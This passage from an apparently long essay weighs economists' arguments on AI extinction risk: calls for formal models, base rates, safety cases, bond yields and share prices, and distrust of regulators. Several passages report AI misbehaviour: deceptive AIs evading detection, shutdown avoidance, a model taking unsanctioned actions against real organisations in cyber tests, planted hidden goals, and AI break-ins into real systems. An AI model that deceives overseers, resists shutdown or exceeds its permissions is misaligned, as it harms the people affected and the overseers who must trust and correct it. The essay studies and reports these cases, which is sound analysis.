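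Simon won partly by luck. Three economists later reran the bet for other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Simon's reasoning was still sound, but it doesn't apply to every danger. A shortage of copper raises the price long before the copper runs out, and anyone who relieves the shortage makes money. An AI that hides its aims gives no such warning, and no one could collect on a bet that humanity would go extinct.

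### Cowen asks for a model

Cowen has made the clearest demand for a model. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him as saying on the EconTalk podcast in 2023 that he had asked well-informed people for a model of how AI was supposed to end the world, and found that nobody had made one in about 20 years of discussion. For COVID and climate change, by contrast, anyone can examine a model's assumptions and see how it performs against data. *Where's the foom?* reproduces his request for a refereed paper in a leading science journal, with a formal model or calibration showing that the risk is fairly high.

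Cowen also gave an example of what a model should include. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had argued that natural selection would favor AIs over people and that selfish, deceptive AIs would spread fastest. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Cowen replied that people choose which AIs to keep and few want a ruthless assistant, so AIs should evolve to please us, at least for a while. He also wanted the model to include contracts that reward AIs for good work, and he asked how Hendrycks could announce a chance of doom above 80% without modeling either people's choices or these contracts.

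A very simple model shows why he had a point. Suppose deceptive AIs seem 10% more useful than honest ones because they hide their mistakes, so each generation of them attracts 10% more users. Users get rid of any AI they catch deceiving them. Deceptive AIs then spread if

1.1 × (1 − share caught) > 1

They spread if users catch fewer than about 9% of them, and die out otherwise. Hendrycks's conclusion and Cowen's are both possible, depending on the catch rate, which neither of them gave. The model can't determine it either, and it would probably change as AIs got better at deception. One reader who took up Cowen's challenge built a model in which alignment improved at first, then fell quickly once AIs became better at deceiving than people were at supervising. By the reader's account, Cowen agreed that the model was cool but not actual evidence.

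Cowen was wrong that nobody had made a model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had published their model of an AI race ten years earlier. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of simplified environments, the best strategy for most goals is to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, one of the papers people sent Cowen, multiplies six probabilities to reach a risk of about 5% by 2070. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors have since published a journal paper on the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity, so anyone who expects us to survive has to say which of these two premises is false.

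None of this fully meets Cowen's request. Turner's theorem concerns perfectly optimal systems, and real systems are not perfectly optimal. Carlsmith's six numbers are his own judgments. No model of AI doom has passed the kind of test against data that Cowen wants, and it is hard to see how one could. Epidemiologists, by contrast, could compare their COVID models with new case counts every week. A comment on Cowen's challenge calls any mathematical model of AI doom at this stage a "pretense of knowledge". The phrase comes from Friedrich Hayek's Nobel lecture, in which he warned economists against false precision.

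Physicists have modeled some unprecedented disasters. *Where's the foom?* lists several, including the fears that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and that the Large Hadron Collider would create dangerous black holes. Scientists at Los Alamos calculated that a burning atmosphere would lose energy faster than it gained it. The collider's physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years. Both groups could rely on well-tested physics, though even that doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction. Nobody has a comparably tested theory of how an AI acquires its aims.

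### Harford on P(doom)

Harford objects to people exchanging probabilities of doom that aren't based on a model. He cites Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has called 10% "not unreasonable" while admitting that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied superforecasters, tests forecasts by defining the event, setting a deadline and waiting, but Harford says this isn't a satisfactory way to test a forecast of human extinction.

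Even an accurate estimate might not help much. Harford tells of planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether it would be met by mainframes or by laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a regulator who knew that the risk from AI was exactly 10% still wouldn't know whether to guard against engineered viruses or against a takeover.

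That is a good argument for discussing how a disaster would happen, but not for doing without numbers. In Jones's spending model, a difference of less than one percentage point in the risk can change the best safety budget from nothing to a large share of GDP. A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to set a budget, and if it spends nothing, it is acting as if the risk were tiny.

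Harford also describes a more promising approach. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project involving Tetlock, AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI-caused losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. The forecasters put the chance of the largest loss at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Their record on small losses will show whether they are any good, although skill at predicting accidents and fraud may not carry over to predicting a takeover.

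### Which record?

If 1,000 civilizations each adopted a technology with a 50% chance of wiping them out, about 500 would survive, and historians in all of them could truthfully report that no technology had ever destroyed their civilization. They would report the same if the technology had been harmless. Survivors will never find their own extinction in the historical record, so its absence is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

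Disasters short of extinction are more informative because they leave survivors to record them. We would know if new technologies had repeatedly killed a tenth of humanity, and the fact that they haven't is a legitimate reason for a low prior. Near misses are evidence for a higher one, but a count of nuclear wars since 1945 would leave them out. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm.

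The estimate also depends on what we compare AI with. The blogger Scott Alexander offers two comparisons in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. There have been about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none killed everyone. But a species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and by his count the newcomer wiped out its predecessor every time. Encounters between very unequal human societies could be a third comparison. For illustration, suppose the weaker side lost control of its future in seven out of ten.

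Laplace's rule turns these counts into estimates. If something has happened k times in n cases, the chance that it happens next time is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

| Comparison | Record | Estimated chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | 0 of 100 | 1% |
| More intelligent successor species | 12 of 12 | 93% |
| Very unequal societies (illustrative) | 7 of 10 | 67% |

Each comparison has flaws. Human ancestors evolved into their successors over many thousands of years, and fossils rarely show whether one species killed off another. Disease caused many of the deaths in the Americas, and Japan kept its independence after American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s. Earlier inventions had no aims of their own, so their record may not apply to a technology that has them, as the Lucas critique would suggest.

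Alexander presents his two comparisons to show that a base rate is no substitute for an argument about which base rate to use. We can also give weight to more than one. Someone who is 90% sure that inventions are the right comparison, and gives the other 10% to unequal societies, gets

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 67% ≈ 7.6%

To stay below 2%, they would have to be more than 98% sure that AI belongs with past inventions. A low prior therefore requires high confidence that AI is just another technology, which is the point in dispute.

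### Not knowing is not safety

Alexander's main point is that "it will be fine" does not follow from "nobody knows what will happen". If a starship a hundred miles long approached Earth, we would have no record of such visits and no model of the aliens' behavior, but nobody would conclude that it was harmless. He also recalls doctors who said early in the COVID pandemic that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, so there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

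He is right about this, but ignorance is no reason for alarm either, so people who are uncertain about AI need evidence about it. Alexander suggests giving a probability of 50% to any claim we know nothing about, but that rule can't be right in general. If we applied it separately to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little", the probabilities would add up to 150%, although at most one of the three can happen.

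### Evidence short of a disaster

Aircraft engineers also have to prevent crashes that have never happened. Aviation rules require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, which engineers take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. Testing can't establish a rate that low. After N hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/N per hour, so a demonstration would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead estimate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent control systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

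Nuclear plant operators in Britain have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the plant is safe enough to run. They don't have to model a meltdown first. Such arguments can still fail, often because safeguards that were supposed to be independent were not. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup generators.

AI companies have begun to write something similar. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk that misalignment in the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a longer argument, which includes the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists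 ways this could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than the company believes. A security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's rating of the risk from misalignment rose from "very low" to "low".

Controlled tests can supply some of the evidence. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. Researchers can also plant a hidden aim in a model and see whether auditors discover it. When Anthropic tried this in 2025, three of four teams found it. The fourth, which had only an ordinary customer's access, did not. This kind of experiment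 begins to measure the "share caught" in the simple model of deceptive AIs.

Incident records are more useful when we know how many cases somebody checked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a fourth in transcripts it had left out. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is some evidence that break-ins are rare, although a model may be a poor judge of faults it shares.

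Outsiders have started to check the companies' arguments. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough, rather than that the safeguards or the training had worked. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but redacted nothing from it.

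METR has reached similar verdicts on the danger from AI that automates research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk was very low, but found the evidence "inadequate to establish this". By November, METR still considered the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

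An economist can fairly cite METR as evidence that the risk from those models was low. But confidence based on models' limited ability will stop being justified as they improve, and hardly any evidence exists yet to replace it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent". She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to seize control, and that companies rarely make standardized claims that outsiders could prove false. Cotra treats this lack of testable evidence as a problem for the companies, whereas Cowen, who wants much the same kind of evidence, treats it as a problem for those who predict doom.

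### Do optimistic forecasts meet the standard?

Some economists partly meet the standard of having a track record or a formal model. Moll has bet his own money on growth staying moderate, on terms that anyone can check, and Restrepo has a formal model of wages after AGI. Neither has a track record, since no economy has had AGI, and Restrepo's model leaves out AI with aims of its own. Gans's jungle economy is the closest thing to a formal model of why an AI would restrain itself, but it no longer gives a reason for restraint if an AI can improve itself without changing its goal. Nobody seems to have published a model, tested against data, that shows people would keep control of AI more capable than themselves.

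Cowen applies a lower standard of evidence to claims about growth than to claims about extinction. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he didn't expect extremely rapid growth soon because interest rates and stock prices looked normal and growth experts such as Charles Jones didn't expect it either, and he asked who he was to disagree with the experts. Yet he doesn't defer in the same way to AI experts on the chance of extinction.

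Cowen could answer that growth economists have a century of data, while AI experts have none on extinction. But the growth data come from economies without AGI, and Jones's later model with Tonetti allows for both modest and explosive growth. Growth economists, like AI experts, are relying on judgment about what happens after AGI, so market prices are better evidence for Cowen.

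## Do market prices show that catastrophe is unlikely?

If investors know that a share selling for $80 will be worth $100 next month, they buy it until the price is close to $100. Economists call a market efficient when its prices already reflect what people know. The assumption that markets are efficient has a good record, since few professional investors beat the market for long. By the same reasoning, calm prices seem to show that informed people don't expect an AI disaster, because the thousands of well-paid analysts who follow AI companies would sell if they did.

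Efficient markets can still be slow to react to unfamiliar dangers. American shares reached a record high on February 19, 2020, weeks after China locked down Wuhan to contain COVID. They then fell by a third in about a month.

### Cowen's challenge

In *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, August 2026), Cowen challenges people who worry about AI to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options and keep the rest of their savings in shares. A put gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a set date. If that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and pays off only if the market crashes. Few of them buy puts, and Cowen suspects that deep down they don't think AI will turn out so badly.

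The writer Tom Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some chance that it kills everyone. He argues that betting on a fall in the market would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Cowen replies that most bad scenarios include a period of alarm before the end, when the owner of a put option could sell it at a profit. Someone objected that by the time people became alarmed, AIs would already control all the infrastructure. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen points out that the objector is already alarmed, and asks why other people wouldn't also recognize the danger, and market prices reflect it, as incidents multiplied.

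Share prices can rise even when investors are alarmed about AI. Suppose investors come to believe that AI will triple a company's profits and that there is a 10% chance it kills everyone. If interest rates stay the same, the first belief triples the value of the shares and the second reduces it by a tenth, so they trade at 2.7 times the old price. Put options bought as a bet on a fall would expire worthless, even though every investor had noticed the danger.

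Whether puts are a good buy also depends on how soon someone expects the disaster. Say a share index stands at 100, and a one-year put with a fixed price of 60 costs 50 cents. If the index falls to 30, the put pays $30, or 60 times its cost, so buying it makes money on average only if the chance of such a crash is above 1 in 60 a year. Ordinary financial crises already account for part of that chance. A person who sees a 20% risk of catastrophe within ten years, and expects a market crash to come first in half of those cases, would add about 1.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a crash, which could well make the put worthwhile. A person who sees a 10% risk within thirty years would add less than 0.2 points, and sellers of this kind of insurance usually charge more than they expect to pay out. Cowen's advice is therefore reasonable for people who expect a disaster soon and with some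 warning, but many worried people expect neither.

Yglesias answered the challenge in September by describing the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI, who mostly told him to bet on a boom. They suggested buying Nvidia shares or getting a job at Anthropic that paid partly in stock. Some recommended call options that pay off only if the whole market rises fast. In financial terms, he says, the opposite of their view is that AI is all a bubble. But he finds it a little embarrassing for them that their view isn't easier to distinguish from optimism.

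Cowen gives little credit for such investments, because shares earn a normal return even if their owner is wrong about AI. He is right about ordinary shares, but the call options expire worthless if the market doesn't take off. People who buy them are risking money on the belief that AI will be transformative, though it is much harder to bet on the belief that AI might kill everyone.

### Betting on the end of the world

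Someone who bets on human extinction cannot collect after winning, so when Caplan and Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not wiped out humanity by January 1, 2030.

This amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. It appeals only to a borrower who thinks the world is fairly likely to end and who would enjoy spending the money first. Borrowers who save the $100 so that they can repay the loan gain nothing from being right. The lender has to trust someone who expects never to repay. Few people will make such bets on a large scale, but everyone who saves or borrows makes a similar decision, because saving is worthwhile only if you expect to be around to spend the money.

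### What interest rates should do

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, turned this observation into the best formal version of the argument from markets. It concerns the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation. Imagine someone deciding whether to lend one more dollar for a year. They will get back 1 + r dollars, but a dollar next year is worth less to them than a dollar now. They are impatient, at a rate of ρ a year. They may be dead, with probability δ. And if their consumption grows by g, they will be richer and need the extra dollar less, to a degree that depends on their risk aversion, γ. They are indifferent about lending when

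(1 + r) × (1 − ρ) × (1 − δ) ÷ (1 + g)^γ = 1

For small numbers, this is close to

r = ρ + δ + γ × g

With impatience of 1%, risk aversion of 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. Growth of 10% would raise it to 11%. A yearly extinction risk of 3% would add three points in either case. Chow and colleagues define the good version of transformative AI as growth above 30% a year, which would put the rate at about 31%.

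Expecting fast growth or expecting extinction would raise interest rates, because either gives people less reason to save. The prediction therefore holds whether investors are hopeful or afraid, but we couldn't tell from a high rate which they were.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds. Payments on these bonds rise with prices, so their yields measure real rates directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries also showed that real rates were higher where forecasters expected more growth. This is decent evidence about ordinary growth, although the bonds have existed for only a few decades and the 20-year periods overlap heavily. It doesn't show how real rates would respond if people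 expected 30% growth, because nobody in the data was forecasting growth that fast.

In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues offered two explanations for the low real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds at the time. Either transformative AI was unlikely for another 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Eugene Fama, who did the most to develop the theory of efficient markets, pointed out that nobody can test whether a price is right without a model of what it should be. A third possible explanation is therefore that the model used to interpret the rates is wrong.

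### Have rates risen?

Long-term real interest rates are no longer low. The American 30-year real rate fell to −0.44% in November 2021, according to Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026). Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports that the Treasury auctioned a 30-year inflation-linked bond at that yield in August 2026, the highest since it resumed selling them in 2010. The 10-year real rate was 2.92% on November 16, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).

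A rise like this would occur if investors began to expect transformative AI, but many other things would also cause one. Tipswatch attributes this year's increase mostly to an inflation shock. The Treasury also sold a 30-year bond at 3.465% in October 2001, when hardly anyone was investing on the basis of AGI. The formula gives 3% for ordinary growth of 2% and no extinction risk. In March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

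The formula also shows that a modest risk of extinction would have little effect. A bond that pays only if humanity survives loses value in proportion to the risk, but the loss is spread over the bond's life.

| Chance of extinction before the bond matures | Added to the 10-year rate | Added to the 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| 50% | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |

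In Jones's model, a 1% risk of extinction over ten years justifies heavy spending on safety. But if every investor believed in that risk, the 10-year interest rate would be only 0.1 percentage points higher. That is less than the 0.29 points it rose in ten days this November, according to EconoTimes. Today's rates are good evidence that investors don't see a 50% chance of extinction within a decade, but we can't use them to tell whether investors put the risk at zero or at 1%.

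### What happens when a new model comes out?

Inflation and government borrowing also affect the level of interest rates, so researchers have looked instead at how rates move when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tracks US bond yields before and after 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields should have risen if the releases made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. Instead, they fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

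Andrews and Farboodi also found that the fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner than before. The pattern does not depend on two or three releases, and it mostly remains after accounting for other economic news.

In the simplest model, the average release led investors to lower either their forecast of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome here is either extinction or a world so rich that nobody needs more money, because an extra dollar is worthless in both. If those changes had added up over 30 releases, investors would have lowered their estimate of the yearly probability by almost three percentage points. Few of them can have started with an estimate that high, so the model is probably missing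 something.

One candidate is inequality. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi describe the mechanism as a shift of wealth toward households that own risky assets. The households that buy safe bonds expect to consume less, so they want to save more. But Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found the opposite in a different model, where people's wealth when AI arrives determines how much AI labor they control. Competition to build wealth before then raises interest rates substantially.

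Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron offer another explanation in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, arguing that falling yields needn't mean investors have become gloomier about growth. As Andrews and Farboodi summarize their work, good news about AI improves the government's expected finances, which makes its debt safer, so lenders accept less interest. Uncertainty can also lower rates, because people save more when they don't know what is coming. With risk aversion of 2, if consumption growth varied by about 10 percentage points from year to year, the real rate would be two percentage points lower. But Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that this explains their result.

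Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open-weight ones. So investors seem to take transformative AI seriously enough to move one of the world's largest markets, but nobody can yet say what they expect AI to do.

### Why high share prices fit both boom and doom

Share prices are even harder to interpret. If a company's dividends grow at the same rate as the economy, a standard formula gives

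share price = next year's dividend ÷ (r − g)

With no extinction risk, impatience of 1% and risk aversion of 1, the interest rate r is always one percentage point above growth, so the share is worth 100 times its dividend however fast the economy grows. With risk aversion of 2, raising growth from 2% to 10% lowers the price from 33 times the dividend to 9 times, because higher interest rates outweigh the higher dividends. Chow and colleagues therefore call the effect of transformative AI on share prices ambiguous. The share prices of AI companies are easier to explain, since investors expect those companies' profits to grow much faster than the economy. But people who worry about catastrophe expect that too, and in the earlier example a 10% chance of extinction lowered the price by only a tenth.

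Comparing shares with a safer investment does not help either. Andrews and Farboodi prove that the relative price of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on what investors expect in the worlds where money still has value. If investors come to see a 20% chance of extinction before 2050, a bond and a share that pay in 2050 each lose a fifth of their value, so the ratio of their prices stays the same.

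This may be why American share prices fell by only a percent or two over the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, although President Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even. An investor who sold everything for cash would have been no better off after a nuclear war, and would have missed the recovery if war was avoided.

### Being right too early

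Efficient markets also need investors who can afford to hold a position until events prove them right. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, named Situational Awareness after his essays, to invest in the AI boom he expected. Economist Writing Every Day's *What If AI Earnings Fall Far Short of Expectations?* (2026) reports that he bought chip and infrastructure shares, reportedly with leverage as high as 400%, and bet against software companies. The fund grew to $45 billion. In late July, investors turned against heavy AI spending and returned to software stocks, so both bets lost money at once. His lenders demanded more collateral, and he had to sell. Cowen puts the loss at $35 billion in two weeks, though he doesn't find the episode especially worrying.

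Aschenbrenner may still be right about AI. But anyone who thinks long-term interest rates are far too low faces the same problem, since a bet that rates will rise could lose money for years before AI changes the economy. Those who see this will bet less, so prices will only partly reflect their beliefs. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month as the sell-off, so an outsider might have taken the fall in AI shares as the alarm that Cowen expects to see in markets. By this account, though, investors were worried about spending.

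Market prices reflect near-term disruption much better, because people who foresee it can profit while money is still useful to them. By early 2026, software shares had fallen by a third from their peak on fears that AI would ruin the companies' business, and IBM had lost 13% in a single day, according to the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. The S&P 500 index of large American companies was still just short of its record. Investors evidently expected AI to hurt some firms but not business as a whole. They had a financial incentive to judge that correctly, but they have no comparable incentive to estimate the chance of extinction, because an investor who estimates it correctly earns no more than one who ignores it.

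## Does distrust of government justify discounting the risk?

If investors gain nothing by correctly estimating the chance of extinction, preventing extinction falls largely to governments. Many economists expect governments to do this badly, mostly for reasons drawn from public choice theory, which treats voters, politicians and regulators as self-interested. Economists call it government failure when state action produces a worse outcome than the market would have.

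### Who gets the rules they want

In the 1960s, American limits on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year, or $25 each. Few voters would study oil quotas to save $25, but a refining company stood to gain millions. George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) used this kind of imbalance to explain why governments adopt rules that hurt most of the public. A politician who refuses favors to ten large industries will face ten well-funded efforts to replace him, while the consumers he protected will barely notice. ProMarket (2021) traces part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who showed that small groups organize more easily than large ones.

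Stigler expected industries to want protection from new rivals even more than cash, because a cash subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it. The board that regulated American airlines had not let any new major airline start since 1938. Railroads won similar protection from trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture.

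Stigler's evidence was weaker than his conclusion. When he tested his theory on the licensing of barbers, lawyers and nine other occupations, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, prefers a milder version of the theory. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he thinks a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition, because only large firms can afford the paperwork.

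Bruce Yandle learned about capture while reviewing proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s. He expected businesses to welcome his attempts to remove costly rules, but some were afraid he would succeed. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) compares these businesses to bootleggers who support laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support the same laws for moral reasons, which lets politicians help the bootleggers while appearing to serve only the public.

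Such rules are hard to remove because the people who fought for them will defend them, but some are eventually removed. Yandle attributed the deregulation of airlines and trucking partly to higher energy prices and population shifts, which had made the old rules expensive even for some of the companies they protected.

### What the 1962 drug amendments cost

In 1962, Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. It acted after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the older law.

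Peltzman published the first serious cost-benefit study of the amendments in 1973. Course notes from Stanford University reproduce his count of new drugs.

| Period | New chemical compounds per year | Other new drugs per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39 | 303 |
| 1955–58 | 42 | 352 |
| 1959–62 | 44 | 239 |
| 1963–66 | 17 | 120 |
| 1967–70 | 15 | 69 |

According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), Peltzman also found that the amendments doubled the cost of developing a drug and raised prices by $50 million a year, without reducing the share of new drugs that didn't work. He put the net cost at $300–400 million a year, mainly from sickness and death that the missing drugs would have prevented.

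Public choice offers an explanation for such excessive caution. An official who approves a harmful drug faces angry victims and a hearing in Congress. If the official delays a good drug, the patients who die usually never learn that it could have saved them. Tabarrok calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard". *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a chapter from a website he co-wrote, compares drug approvals before and after 1962, the United States with other countries, and approved uses of drugs with prescriptions for other uses, which are less regulated. It concludes that the FDA does more harm than good.

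Introductions of new compounds were not declining before 1962, so an existing trend can't easily explain the drop. But drug research also became less productive in Britain, where the rules were looser, so the amendments probably caused only part of the drop.

Peltzman's method could favor strict regulation if the potential disaster were large enough. He compared the losses from delay with the benefit of preventing a disaster, and Reason reports that he had in mind one like thalidomide. If Jones is right that removing a 1% risk of extinction is worth more than a year's output, the same cost-benefit test could favor AI rules that would be too expensive to justify for a sedative.

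### From drugs and reactors to AI

Cowen and Tabarrok's blog, Marginal Revolution, reprinted Stigler's thesis in *Quote of the Day* (2018) without mentioning AI. Others have applied the thesis to AI. When American senators proposed an AI agency that would license developers, Reason objected that the rules could benefit a handful of companies that already had billions of dollars and a large head start. In *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, the economist adds that regulators lack foresight, pointing out that officials failed to anticipate the effects of technologies from the printing press to the internet.

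Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, argues for "permissionless innovation". The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes this as letting people experiment unless a technology poses a concrete near-term threat, and using specific laws to deal with specific abuses. His main precedent is the internet, which developed in the 1990s without a dedicated federal agency. Faster, Please!'s *The negative feedback loop that could “doom” AI* quotes him and warns that bad rules are hard to fix, citing the National Environmental Policy Act, which Congress has changed only slightly in half a century.

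The claim that large laboratories gain from licensing fits Peltzman's version of capture better than Stigler's. Stigler noticed that politics often favors small firms. Under the oil import system, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8%. A licensing law for AI could similarly exempt small developers, so whether it would entrench the leading laboratories depends on its details.

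Nuclear power is the standard example of the harm too much caution does. American regulators authorized no new reactors between 1978 and 2012, partly because safety rules had made them so expensive, and partly because gas was cheap and demand for electricity grew slowly. Our World in Data estimates that coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes about 0.03, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours a year. Generating that much electricity from coal would kill about 200 people a year, while the reactor would kill about one every four years.

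This is a strong case against how governments regulated reactors, but it depends on decades of data about deaths. Nobody has comparable data on AI more capable than people. Governments also control plutonium and enriched uranium strictly, and few economists think those rules should be looser, because the possible harm is much greater than from reactors. An AI policy could likewise be strict about a few dangerous capabilities and relaxed about the rest.

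AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* also argues, against the pessimists, that regulating one industry does not stop progress in the others. This is less reassuring for AI because nearly every industry could use it, so badly designed limits on AI could do far more harm than the limits on reactors did.

### Harmful rules and small dangers

All of these arguments are about the effects of regulation. They leave open how likely a catastrophe is, as a simple formula shows:

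value of a rule = risk × share of the risk removed × value of avoiding the disaster − cost of the rule

Distrust of regulators can justify rejecting a rule without changing the estimate of the risk. At Jones's figure of $100,000 per person, removing a 1% risk is worth about $34 trillion to Americans. Suppose a rule costs $100 billion. If competent regulators would use it to remove 2% of that 1% risk, the rule is worth $680 billion and the government should adopt it. If captured regulators would remove only 0.1% of the same risk, the rule is worth $34 billion and the government should not adopt it.

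Some writers nevertheless treat an argument against regulation as evidence that AI is safe. Aussienomics' *The real doomsday scenario* says AI is no more of a risk to humanity than a Google search and calls the scare a case of rent seeking, which means using politics to gain income without producing more. AI companies may well exaggerate the danger for profit. But if they would warn about catastrophe whether or not it was coming, their warnings aren't evidence either way, so we have no reason to lower our estimate of the risk because of them. Similarly, the bootleggers' profits in Yandle's example don't affect whether alcohol is harmful.

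Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is one of the most prominent skeptics of AI regulation, according to Robert Wiblin's interview summary. But Ball still takes the risk seriously. He thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years, and he considers AI-assisted bioweapons research "a real threat model, obviously".

Distrust of government can be a reason to think the risk is higher. Smith, for instance, expects governments to step in before AI's owners bid up the price of food and energy beyond what ordinary people can pay. Someone who thinks governments are usually slow or captured should trust that safeguard less. It would be inconsistent to count on governments when estimating the danger and then call them hopeless when someone proposes a law.

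Regulation could also add to the risk. If a licensing system left one or two companies in control of advanced AI, or gave a government the power to decide who could use it, a small group might gain lasting control over everyone else. This is a good objection to particular rules, but it assumes that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous.

### When people dislike the remedy

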